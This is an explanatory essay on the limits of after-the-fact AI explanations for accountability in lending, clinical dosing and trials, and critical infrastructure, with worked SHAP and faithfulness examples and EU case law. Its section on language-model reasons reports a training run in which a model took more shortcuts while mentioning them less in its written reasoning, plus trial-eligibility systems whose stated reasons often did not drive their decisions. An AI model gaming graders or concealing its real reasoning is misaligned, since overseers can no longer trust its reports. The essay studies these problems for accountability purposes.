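# Why explaining an AI decision after the fact is not enough for accountability in healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure

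## What accountability asks for and what an explanation supplies

Banks, hospitals and utilities now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make, or heavily influence, decisions that their staff used to make. Accountability for these decisions concerns who must answer for any harm, to whom, and with what consequences. The usual proposal has been for software to work out reasons for what the system did, and for the organisation to pass this explanation to the person affected, a regulator or a court. The research field of explainable AI develops methods for this, and the idea has wide official backing. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of AI ethics guidelines from around the world in which explainability, together with related ideas such as transparency, was the most prominent principle.

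When a bank's scoring model refuses a loan, the bank can give reasons afterwards, and the applicant may be able to use them to correct an error or apply again. A hospital can also explain why its dosing software recommended ten times the right amount of a drug, which a nurse then gave, but the patient may already have died. A gas plant can explain why its control system opened a valve that should have stayed shut, but the gas will have escaped before anyone studies the explanation.

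### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on the institutions of the European Union, Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge, and the actor may face consequences. An actor may be a person or an organisation, and a forum may be a court, an audit office, a parliament, a professional tribunal or a journalist. Writers on AI have since adopted this definition. *LAAF* (2026), a review of 122 peer-reviewed studies of accountability in applications built on language models, found it the dominant framing among studies that define the term.

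Theorists disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some would require only reporting and debate. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even one the forum never imposes, separates answering to someone from volunteering information. Fines, damages and a ruined reputation all count as consequences, as does a veto, since some forums can block or amend the decision.

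For the refused loan, the actor is the bank, and the forum may be a court, an ombudsman or a banking supervisor. The drug dose involves more actors. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) trace a chain from the people who collect the data, through the model's developers, to the clinicians who act on its output. Each group answers to its own authority, no authority oversees the whole chain, and the patient sees only one system. This makes it hard for a forum to determine who is responsible, a difficulty political theorists call the problem of many hands.

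The actor has to be a person or an organisation, not the AI system itself. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, concludes that in too many cases people cannot question today's systems, discuss the answers with them or sanction them. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, reject the phrase "accountable algorithms" because software has no moral agency and so owes nobody anything. Language models can now answer questions about their output at length, which meets part of Kun's complaint, but nobody can fine a model or strike it off a professional register.

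Transparency, liability and blame often stand in for accountability, but each is different from it. Transparency makes information available without obliging any particular person to scrutinise it or anyone to respond, which is why *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) calls it passive. Liability is a duty to compensate, and it can arise without fault. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) points out that under US product liability law, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without any inquiry into how the maker chose the design, so the maker's explanation is irrelevant. Blame belongs to whoever caused a harm through faulty action, but it can be misdirected. Cooper and colleagues describe the computer as a frequent scapegoat, although it is no more guilty than the bullet in a shooting.

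### Three kinds of explanation for one refused loan

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision, produced after the system has made it. Some models, such as a small linear regression, do not need one because a person can work through the calculation by hand. People cannot do this with larger models, so they use a separate method to explain an individual output.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a model on 800 real loan applications from 1970s Germany, tested it on another 200, and treated a predicted risk above 25% as a refusal. The model predicted a 70% risk for one applicant, who wanted 48 months to repay.

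A feature attribution shows how much each input raised or lowered the output. SHAP, the most widely used method, measures how much a feature shifts the prediction and averages that effect over all possible combinations of features. Put into words, its result for this applicant would be, "The length of the loan raised your predicted risk most, your low checking balance also raised it, and your credit history lowered it." The raw result is a set of numbers such as +0.135, which few applicants could use.

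A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues did not compute one here, but an example might be "If you had asked to repay over 18 months, the bank would have approved the loan."

The newest form of explanation is a set of reasons written by a language model. The model may have made the decision itself, or it may put another model's attribution into prose, as in this study. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the SHAP values, the applicant's details and the averages for approved applicants, and wrote that the 48-month term counted most against the application because approved applicants had asked for around 18 months on average.

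These forms match what courts usually want to know. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, reduced legal demands for explanation to three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. They argued that engineers can mostly answer these by varying the inputs and watching the output, without examining the system's internal workings, and that the law should require the same explanations from AI as from people. They also called explanation "but one tool" among several.

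An explanation given after the fact may not be faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's behaviour for the input in question. How much of what accountability requires would a perfectly faithful explanation supply?

### What a severe decision needs

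Where a decision can kill, ruin or cut off a town's heating, accountability needs five things:

- a true account of what happened
- a person with the power to intervene
- a limit on the damage
- evidence that survives
- a party who pays or repairs

A faithful explanation can supply the account, or much of it, and part of the evidence.

Intervention and limits are on this list because control and accountability are hard to separate once harm is irreversible. Bovens treats accountability as something that happens after the fact and as only one form of control, so on his strict usage an emergency stop is a means of control but not part of accountability. Yet an engineer can answer to a forum for failing to stop a valve only if she had the means to stop it. If she had none, the question goes to whoever left her without it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes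 accountability part of its definition of control: identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or constrain it while that can still alter the outcome, and they must answer for failing to use that ability.

The account has to cover what the organisation did as well as how the model calculated its score. In the German loan study, the researchers chose the 25% threshold to get enough refusals for their statistics, and at that level the model turned down 134 of the 200 test applicants. Somebody with a predicted risk of 30% would be refused because of that choice. A feature attribution divides the score among the inputs but does not explain the threshold. A bank's threshold is also a human decision, and the bank owes a justification for it that no analysis of the model contains. Leonelli (2026) argues more broadly in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*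 that these methods identify influential inputs, but not whether the prediction meets any explicit standard or who is responsible for it.

Whether people can intervene depends on how their organisation arranges its work. Bagave and colleagues draw on earlier research that sets two conditions for answering for a clinical decision: control over the decision, and sufficient understanding of it and its consequences. An explanation may help the nurse understand the decision, but it doesn't provide the authority to withhold the dose or the time to query it. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) distinguishes systems whose output a human can override from systems in which certain actions wait for human approval. In the case of the tenfold dose, a right to override helps only if somebody notices that the dose is wrong.

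On limiting damage, Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that meaningful control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it before the point of no return. A maximum dose built into an infusion pump constrains the decision even if no one understands the software that recommended the dose. An explanation does not help a patient who has already received the drug, but it can reduce later harm. Engineers who learn why the software erred may fix it, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues count better future decisions among the good reasons for demanding an explanation.

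Evidence matters because a forum may meet a year or more after the event. A doctor sued by a patient can usually still give the reasons for a diagnosis. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that an AI system does not automatically store information about its decisions, so its designers have to build that in. The bank's letter to the applicant mainly proves what the bank told her. To check whether the letter is accurate, an investigator needs the inputs and the version of the model that ran that day. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* therefore asks for a record of the reasoning as it occurred, rather than a summary written later. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that even a complete record makes people answerable without attaching any consequence.

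An explanation can do least to provide payment and repair, which are also the part of accountability that researchers address least often, according to *LAAF*. Knowing the reasons for a decision helps a victim where the law requires proof of fault, as in most discrimination cases. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't need those reasons. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms to which many people contribute, because it moves the cost of bad luck from the victim to those best placed to prevent the harm.

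Lima and colleagues go further and argue that explanations can wrongly shift responsibility onto the machine, by making it seem to have reasons, or onto the person it judged, by making them seem to have had control. Their case is largely philosophical, though it draws on experiments in which people blamed AI systems for harm much as they blame humans. The loan letter raises the same concern because it attributes the refusal to the applicant's own request for 48 months and does not justify the bank's choice of model or threshold.

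### Before, during and after

Much of this depends on timing. "Before" is the period until the system takes in the data for a particular case. "During" runs from then until its output has taken effect, which may be days for a loan, minutes for a dose and seconds for a valve. "After" is everything later. An organisation has three controls besides explanation, and each has a place on this timeline. Halting stops a running system or prevents its output from taking effect. Bounding sets limits in advance on which actions can take effect, and something outside the system enforces them. Recording documents each decision as it happens, including the input, the system version, the output, who approved it and what followed.

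| | Before the decision | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Choose a method | Show reasons to a reviewer, if there is one | Give reasons to the person affected or to a forum |
| Halting | Fit and test the stop; name who may use it | Stop the system or disconnect it | Investigate, then restart or withdraw it |
| Bounding | Fix the limits | Block whatever falls outside them | Revise the limits |
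| Recording | Decide what to log | Write the entry | Use it as evidence |

Explaining appears once in the middle column. A doctor who sees the software's reasons alongside its recommended dose can review them before the drug reaches the patient, so the explanation could in principle prevent an error if the doctor notices what is wrong. For the valve, there may be no reviewer.

### What the three sectors share

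Finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure belong together because wrong decisions there can do severe harm to people who have little chance to opt out. A patient under anaesthetic does not choose the dosing software, a household has one gas network, and most lenders use a scoring model to assess people who need credit. The operators also generally need a licence or similar authorisation, so there is already a regulator that can restrict or close them. Most users of AI answer to forums that lack this power.

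These differences affect the choice of controls. *LAAF* bases that choice largely on whether a human sees the output before anyone acts on it and whether the person affected can be identified. A refused applicant is identifiable and usually has some weeks to object, and the harm, although it can be grave, is the easiest of the three to reverse. A patient is just as identifiable, and a clinician normally sees the software's output before it affects treatment, but time is short. The valve command may take effect without any human seeing it, and it endangers whoever lives nearby. Where output takes effect directly, *LAAF* relies less on human review and more on monitoring by the institution and systems that decline to act when uncertain.

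The law on explanations follows the same divide. US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, as Shanklin and colleagues set out. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on many high-risk systems, including credit scoring, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that critical infrastructure is the one category on the Act's list that the right excludes. The gas plant's neighbours therefore could not use that right to ask why the valve opened.

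## Why an explanation may not describe the decision that was made

People who are entitled to reasons for a decision receive whatever the organisation's explanation method produces. That method typically runs the model on altered versions of the case, records how the output changes, and summarises the results. Somebody must choose which alterations to try and how to combine the results. There are usually several defensible ways to do this, and they can produce different reasons for the same decision.

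### How each method builds an explanation

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, imitates the model in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. For a refused loan application, it works as follows:

1. Generate a few thousand variants of the application by altering its features at random.
2. Run the bank's model on every variant and keep the predicted risks.
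3. Weight the variants so that those most like the real application count most.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results.
5. Report the coefficients of the simple model as the influence of each feature.

With text, the variants leave out words, and with images they mask patches of the picture, as *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes. In symbols, the explanation $\xi(x)$ of a case $x$ is

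$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the bank's model, $G$ is a family of simple models and $g$ is one of them. The weighting $\pi_x$ sets how quickly a variant's importance falls with distance from $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the outputs of $f$ on the weighted variants, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, for example the number of features in $g$. The user chooses the neighbourhood's width. If the model's risk score bends sharply near the applicant, a narrow neighbourhood and a wide one will give different coefficients.

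Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the same idea, with features as the members and the prediction as the proceeds. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

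$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the size of that group. The model needs a value for every input, so $v(S)$ is its output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have values from a reference, such as an approved applicant or a sample of past applicants. The square bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ also switches to the applicant's value. The fraction is the chance that exactly the features in $S$ switch before $i$ if features switch one at a time in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average effect of switching feature $i$ across all orders, and the values of $\phi_i$ for all features add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score.

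Lundberg and Lee showed that only one division of this additive kind has certain desirable properties, which is much of the appeal of SHAP. But that division is unique only once somebody has chosen the reference. Calculating it exactly also takes a lot of computation, since twenty features form more than a million groups, so software normally estimates it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several methods for doing this, some of which suit only one type of model.

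Counterfactual search solves a different problem. If the bank refuses every applicant whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the method looks for the nearest application $x'$ that the bank would have approved:

$$\min_{x'}\;d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\le\tau$$

The distance $d$ measures how different two applications are. The explanation is the difference between $x$ and the $x'$ that the search finds, such as a shorter term or a higher income. The explanation depends on how $d$ is defined, because no mathematical fact determines whether taking six months off the term is a smaller change than adding 500 euros in savings.

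### A notice that omits the factor worth correcting

In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to select the principal reasons that US lenders must give for refusing credit. Their procedure groups related features into factors, divides the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile among those factors, and names the ones with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues tested the logic of this procedure on an invented applicant with four problems: a short credit history, most of the available credit already borrowed, missed payments and several recent inquiries from other lenders.

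The model scores the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. Delinquency adds 3 to the score and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Short history and high utilisation add 4, but only when they occur together. In half of all possible orders, utilisation switches before history and adds nothing. In the other half, it switches after history and adds the full 4. Its average is therefore 2, as is history's. A notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries because they have the highest averages.

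A cut-off shows what this can mean for the applicant. Suppose the score is 3.5 above the highest that the bank accepts.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in score if the applicant corrects only this | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency (named) | 3 | 3 | 0.5 over the cut-off, refused |
| Inquiries (named) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 over, refused |
| Short history (not named) | 2 | 4 | 0.5 under, approved |
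| High utilisation (not named) | 2 | 4 | 0.5 under, approved |

Correcting both named factors would also secure the loan, since the score would fall by 5.5. But if the utilisation figure is a mistake in the credit file, the applicant could reverse the refusal by correcting that one entry, and the notice gives no reason to check it. A counterfactual search that counted each corrected factor as one step would immediately find utilisation or history.

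The Shapley calculation is correct. Its four shares add up to 9.5, which is exactly how far the applicant is from the reference profile. Crediting history and utilisation with 4 each would count the same effect twice and bring the total to 13.5. Ranking factors by what each correction achieves alone would not always help either. Shanklin and colleagues give the opposite case, a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither. A bank therefore has grounds for naming different reasons depending on whether it wants to apportion responsibility for a score or help people correct their files.

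The choice of reference profile can cause a similar problem. Applicants want to know what separated their application from an approved one, so Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing them with somebody who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published example used a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. Compared with that profile, an income typical of people who narrowly qualify can still count as a reason for refusal.

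### Four methods and one prediction

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, by Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), shows how far explanation methods can diverge. The researchers trained a model on census records to predict income from 12 inputs, then explained its prediction for one person with two versions of SHAP, with LIME and with DiCE, a counterfactual method. The four explanations of the same prediction differed markedly. One version of SHAP gave the first input a large share of the importance, while DiCE ranked the ninth input highest.

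Explanation methods may measure different things, so each may be right about what it measures. Bordt and colleagues accept this and argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, only many properties that somebody could choose to describe. Someone who receives a refusal letter sees a reason but does not learn which of these properties the bank was describing.

The problem remains even when only one explanation method is used. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual in the German credit data from the 1970s. They also trained two types of model on the same task. For a typical applicant on whom both models agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model worked for the other. A bank may have chosen between two such models for speed or out of habit, but the advice it gives to refused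 applicants depends on that choice.

Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on a breast cancer dataset to 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier again on labels they had assigned at random, so that it had nothing real to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. A clinician who finds an explanation plausible has therefore learned little about whether the model is any good.

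Small decisions about data preparation can also change an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on census data, froze it, and then rounded people's ages into three, five or ten bands before the model received them. Depending on the banding, between 45% and 94% of the 120 people tested had a large change in their SHAP values while their predicted class stayed the same. These figures might overstate the problem, since some of the change is legitimate because the model received a slightly different age. The order of the features also barely changed, and the top three were typically the same. Rounding would therefore usually leave a letter that lists reasons in order unchanged, but not one that quotes the SHAP values. LIME was less stable even on identical inputs, where its repeated runs agreed 2.5 to 4.6 times less well than repeated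 runs of SHAP.

Some reasons are not in the data. Bordt and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that has a patient's age and blood pressure but no information about smoking. If smoking caused the disease, an explanation method may point to age, because it can only use the features the model has.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on whether the explainer and the recipient want the same thing. In what Bordt and colleagues call a cooperative setting, everyone wants the system to work. This is true of engineers debugging a model, and mostly true of a company and the doctors helping it build a skin cancer detector. Having several explanations then helps, since each may expose a different fault. In an adversarial setting, the interests conflict, as when an applicant wants to contest a refusal and the bank wants it to stand. The provider can then choose the explanation that suits it best.

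A cooperative setting can also become adversarial. A hospital and its patient both want the right dose, but after a fatal overdose the hospital may be defending itself in court against the patient's family. A gas company that explained its control software candidly to its own engineers has different incentives when explaining it to a prosecutor. Answering to a court or other forum is therefore often adversarial, even where the work itself is cooperative.

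Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with access to the system should set the explanations aside and test its decisions directly, for example by submitting a set of cases and comparing how it treats different groups. The examiner would need the same access just to check that an explanation matches the model. They leave open how much of what matters legally such tests can reveal. The argument is persuasive for a regulator, but an individual applicant can seldom query the bank's model and may have only the letter.

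### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

When explanations differ, researchers can try to measure which one is most faithful to the model. They have devised many such measures, and Shanklin and colleagues compare three of the best known. In each, $s(x)$ is the model's score for the output it produced in case $x$.

Infidelity tests whether an attribution predicts how the score will move. It applies many small changes $I$ to the input and compares the change in score that the attributions $\phi$ imply with the change that occurs:

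$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over the changes tried, and $\phi^\top I$ is the sum of each attribution multiplied by the change in its feature. A lower value is better.

The other two measures look only at the set $R$ of features that an explanation singles out. Sufficiency keeps those features, removes everything else and asks how much of the score disappears:

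$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_{\text{only }R})$$

A low value is good, because it means the chosen features support the output nearly on their own. Comprehensiveness removes the chosen features and keeps the rest:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\text{without }R})$$

Here a high value is good, because the output depended on what the explanation picked out.

The refused applicant from the previous example shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. The original notice names delinquency and inquiries, while an alternative names delinquency and utilisation. Removing a factor here means resetting it to the reference profile. Keeping only delinquency and inquiries preserves 5.5 of the 9.5 points, a loss of 4. Keeping only delinquency and utilisation preserves just 3, a loss of 6.5, because utilisation adds nothing without a short history. The original notice therefore does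 better on sufficiency. But removing the named factors lowers the score by 5.5 for the original notice and by 7 for the alternative, so the alternative does better on comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which all three measures disagree. Their model has four inputs, each on or off, and produces a score of 20 when all are on. Three candidate explanations assign different attributions to the inputs, and each selects the two inputs with the highest attributions.

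| Explanation | Attributions to inputs 1 to 4 | Inputs singled out | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A is perfect by the first measure but the worst of the three explanations by the other two. Switching off input 1 alone lowers the score by 12 points, which is exactly the figure A gives. But keeping only inputs 1 and 2 leaves a score of 1, because they add almost nothing without the others. The model is an ordinary one in which switching on an input never lowers the score.

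Shanklin and colleagues still consider faithfulness meaningful. In their view, all the measures compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, and they differ because the explanation's claim is ambiguous. "These were the reasons" can mean that the refusal depended on these factors, or that these factors were enough to produce it. Once the explanation's purpose settles which claim is meant, a test can give a definite answer. If a letter is meant to help people correct their files, its claim is closer to the one comprehensiveness tests. A bank that says "we checked our explanations for faithfulness" therefore tells a regulator little unless it also states which measure it used and why that measure fits the letter's purpose.

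### Reasons written by a language model

When a language model puts a SHAP result into prose, any flaws in the result carry over. When the model makes the decision itself and then writes its reasons, those reasons are more text from the same model, with no separate calculation behind them, and nothing guarantees that they describe what produced the decision. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives readers more to inspect, and the reasoning may well influence the answer, but the text can still leave out other influences.

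*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of earning a good grade without doing the task as intended. Over the course of training, language about shortcuts in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in a forum post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

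The run was small and did not feed into any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. The direction of the change is still informative, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning. The penalty changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. A hospital or bank that rewarded a model for reasons that read well to an auditor would risk unintentionally creating the same gap between the model's stated reasons and its behavior.

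*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests the written reasons that AI systems give when deciding whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. Such a system reads the patient's record and the trial's entry criteria, then returns a decision with reasons. The researchers took patients whom a system had declared ineligible, edited their records so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and ran the system again. If those reasons had determined the decision, the system should now declare the patient eligible.

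Often the decision did not change. The best of the systems built on language models alone, which reasoned step by step with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reversed its decision in 65.0% of cases. The same approach with the newer GPT-5 did so in 59.5%, and the weakest system in only 26.6%. A patient may fail several criteria while the system mentions just one, so the stated reason may be true but incomplete. To test this, the researchers asked one system to list every change that would be needed. Its rate rose from 48.9% to 57.7%, which suggests that incompleteness explains some of the failures but not most of them.

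The test has errors. A language model made the edits, a second one checked them, and a clinician who reviewed a sample judged about 80% valid. Even if every invalid edit accounted for one unchanged decision, the best system would still have kept its decision in nearly a fifth of the valid cases. The patient records were synthetic, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the rates describe the systems tested and not the strongest current ones. The method would work equally well on a new model, and a hospital could run it before relying on the reasons a system gives.

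The study also presents an alternative system, VERDICT. In VERDICT, a language model only translates the trial criteria and the patient's record into logical statements. A solver, a conventional program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then makes the decision. A related solver finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse it. Within the logical version of the case, the stated reasons must be the real ones, because the solver derived the decision from them.

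This did not reduce accuracy. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, with GPT-4.1 doing the translation, VERDICT reached an F1 score of 0.900, against 0.884 for the best competitor. F1 penalises both missed and false matches, and a perfect score is 1. On a second set of 363 pairs, using GPT-5 mini, VERDICT scored 0.828 against 0.776. It was also more consistent. The researchers wrote explicit rules for handling missing information, such as an unreported test result. The systems that decided in ordinary language reached the outcome those rules required in only 71% to 81% of cases, even when the rules had already been applied to each criterion.

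VERDICT can still be wrong about the patient. If the language model misreads the record, the solver will apply valid logic to a false statement. Of the 59 cases in the second set where VERDICT disagreed with the official judgment, the researchers traced 10 to mistranslation and 31 to assumptions about missing information. But a clinician can see the false statement or the assumption and correct it.

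### How far readable models avoid the problem

VERDICT belongs to a broader school of thought. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read instead. Rudin reasoned that an explanation that agreed with the model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for data with a moderate number of meaningful features. One example was a list of three rules, based on age, sex and criminal record, that predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use.

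This reply is strong for loans. If a scorecard adds a fixed number of points for each problem in the file, removing one problem lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the file contains. The problem's Shapley share therefore equals the effect of correcting it, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness favour the same reasons. When two problems interact, a readable model can state the interaction as a rule, such as "short history together with high utilisation adds 4 points". Anyone who reads that rule can see that fixing either problem removes the penalty, which the Shapley-based notice did not show.

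A bank has some discretion, because it can often choose among several equally accurate scorecards that would give an applicant different reasons. It still has to justify its cut-off. But the reasons the applicant gets describe the scorecard the bank chose, and an outsider can check them by hand. Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, though in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict.

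Interpretable models are harder to build for images. Even a short rule about individual pixels would be impossible to understand, because a single pixel in a chest scan means nothing by itself. Rudin and others have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so that a radiologist can see which earlier scan a suspicious patch resembled. The radiologist can inspect the comparison, but a neural network still determines which patches count as similar, and the radiologist may not be able to tell whether it responded to the shape of a tumour or to the contrast of the image.

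A similar division of labour is possible with text. VERDICT is a good example, because people can follow how it reaches a decision, although they still can't see how it interprets the documents. This compromise is worthwhile when the criteria are already written down, as they are for clinical trials and many lending policies. It helps less with free-form judgments, such as whether a patient's own account of chest pain suggests an emergency, because nobody has written down the criteria that a solver would need.

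AI agents, which carry out chains of actions through software tools, are the hardest case for this approach. Suppose an agent at the gas plant reads sensor logs, runs a simulation, searches the maintenance records and then proposes to open a valve. Engineers can write a readable rule for whether the valve may open at a given pressure, but they cannot easily write one that explains why the agent searched those records, relied on one sensor over another or stopped searching when it did, because each step depends on what the previous one returned. The most readily available account of those steps is the agent's own written reasoning, and written reasoning became less complete in Google's training run.

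## What a legal right to an explanation gives people and what it leaves out

Several laws entitle people to reasons for an automated decision, even when the system is hard to explain. The laws differ in which decisions they cover, who must give the reasons and how much that party must disclose. Someone refused a loan can usually rely on at least one of these laws, but a patient often cannot, and people living near a gas plant almost never can.

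### The GDPR and the question of who decided

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

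Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a doctor reads the software's recommendation and then makes a real decision about the dose, the article does not apply, so the right to information about the software's logic generally does not apply either.

The German credit agency SCHUFA made a similar argument after a bank refused someone a loan based on a score SCHUFA had calculated. It said that only the bank had made a decision. Under that reading, the applicant might have received no explanation from either, because the bank could hardly explain a calculation it had not performed. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

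### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on what the explanation must contain is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose the logic. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more. It had already provided a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not understand from this information how the agency had forecast her behaviour, and that the agency had infringed the GDPR.

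The ruling was final, but CK got nothing from it. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city replied that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had supplied no new information since losing the case. CK took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court. Its judges could not enforce an order to explain without deciding what an explanation consists of, so they appointed an expert, who asked for four things:

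- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had given CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, whereas the profiling behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna judges observed that the right would be useless if a company could satisfy it with incorrect information. They referred the case to the Court of Justice in February 2022, and it was then paused for 14 months while that court decided SCHUFA and the Vienna judges considered the result.

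The Court answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the ruling CK was trying to enforce. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to obtain the result. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. It also held that the agency must explain the gap between the profile it had reported to CK and the one that led to her being refused.

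The phrase "actually applied" comes close to making faithfulness a legal requirement, but the Court did not say how to measure it. The Court suggested using a counterfactual as the explanation. A single refusal usually has many valid counterfactuals, so a company could pick the one that suits it and arguably still comply.

The expert's list would have let CK compare her score with other people's, but it contained their data, and the agency regarded its method as secret. The Court ruled that a company must give such material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, welcomes this as a first step but notes that consumers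 still have no direct claim to the scoring logic.

The Court explained in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that it does not settle the dispute itself, so the case went back to Vienna.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act closes one gap in the GDPR. Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a member of staff had the final say. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation covers more of the organisation's own conduct than a feature attribution does. For example, a bank explaining the main elements of a refusal should arguably mention its cut-off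 as well as the applicant's data.

The article covers only the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and only where other EU law does not already give the same right. Besides credit scoring, the list includes life and health insurance pricing and emergency patient triage. The article's exception for critical infrastructure has some logic, since a command to open a valve is not a decision about a particular person. But the exception leaves out a setting where a single wrong output can injure many people.

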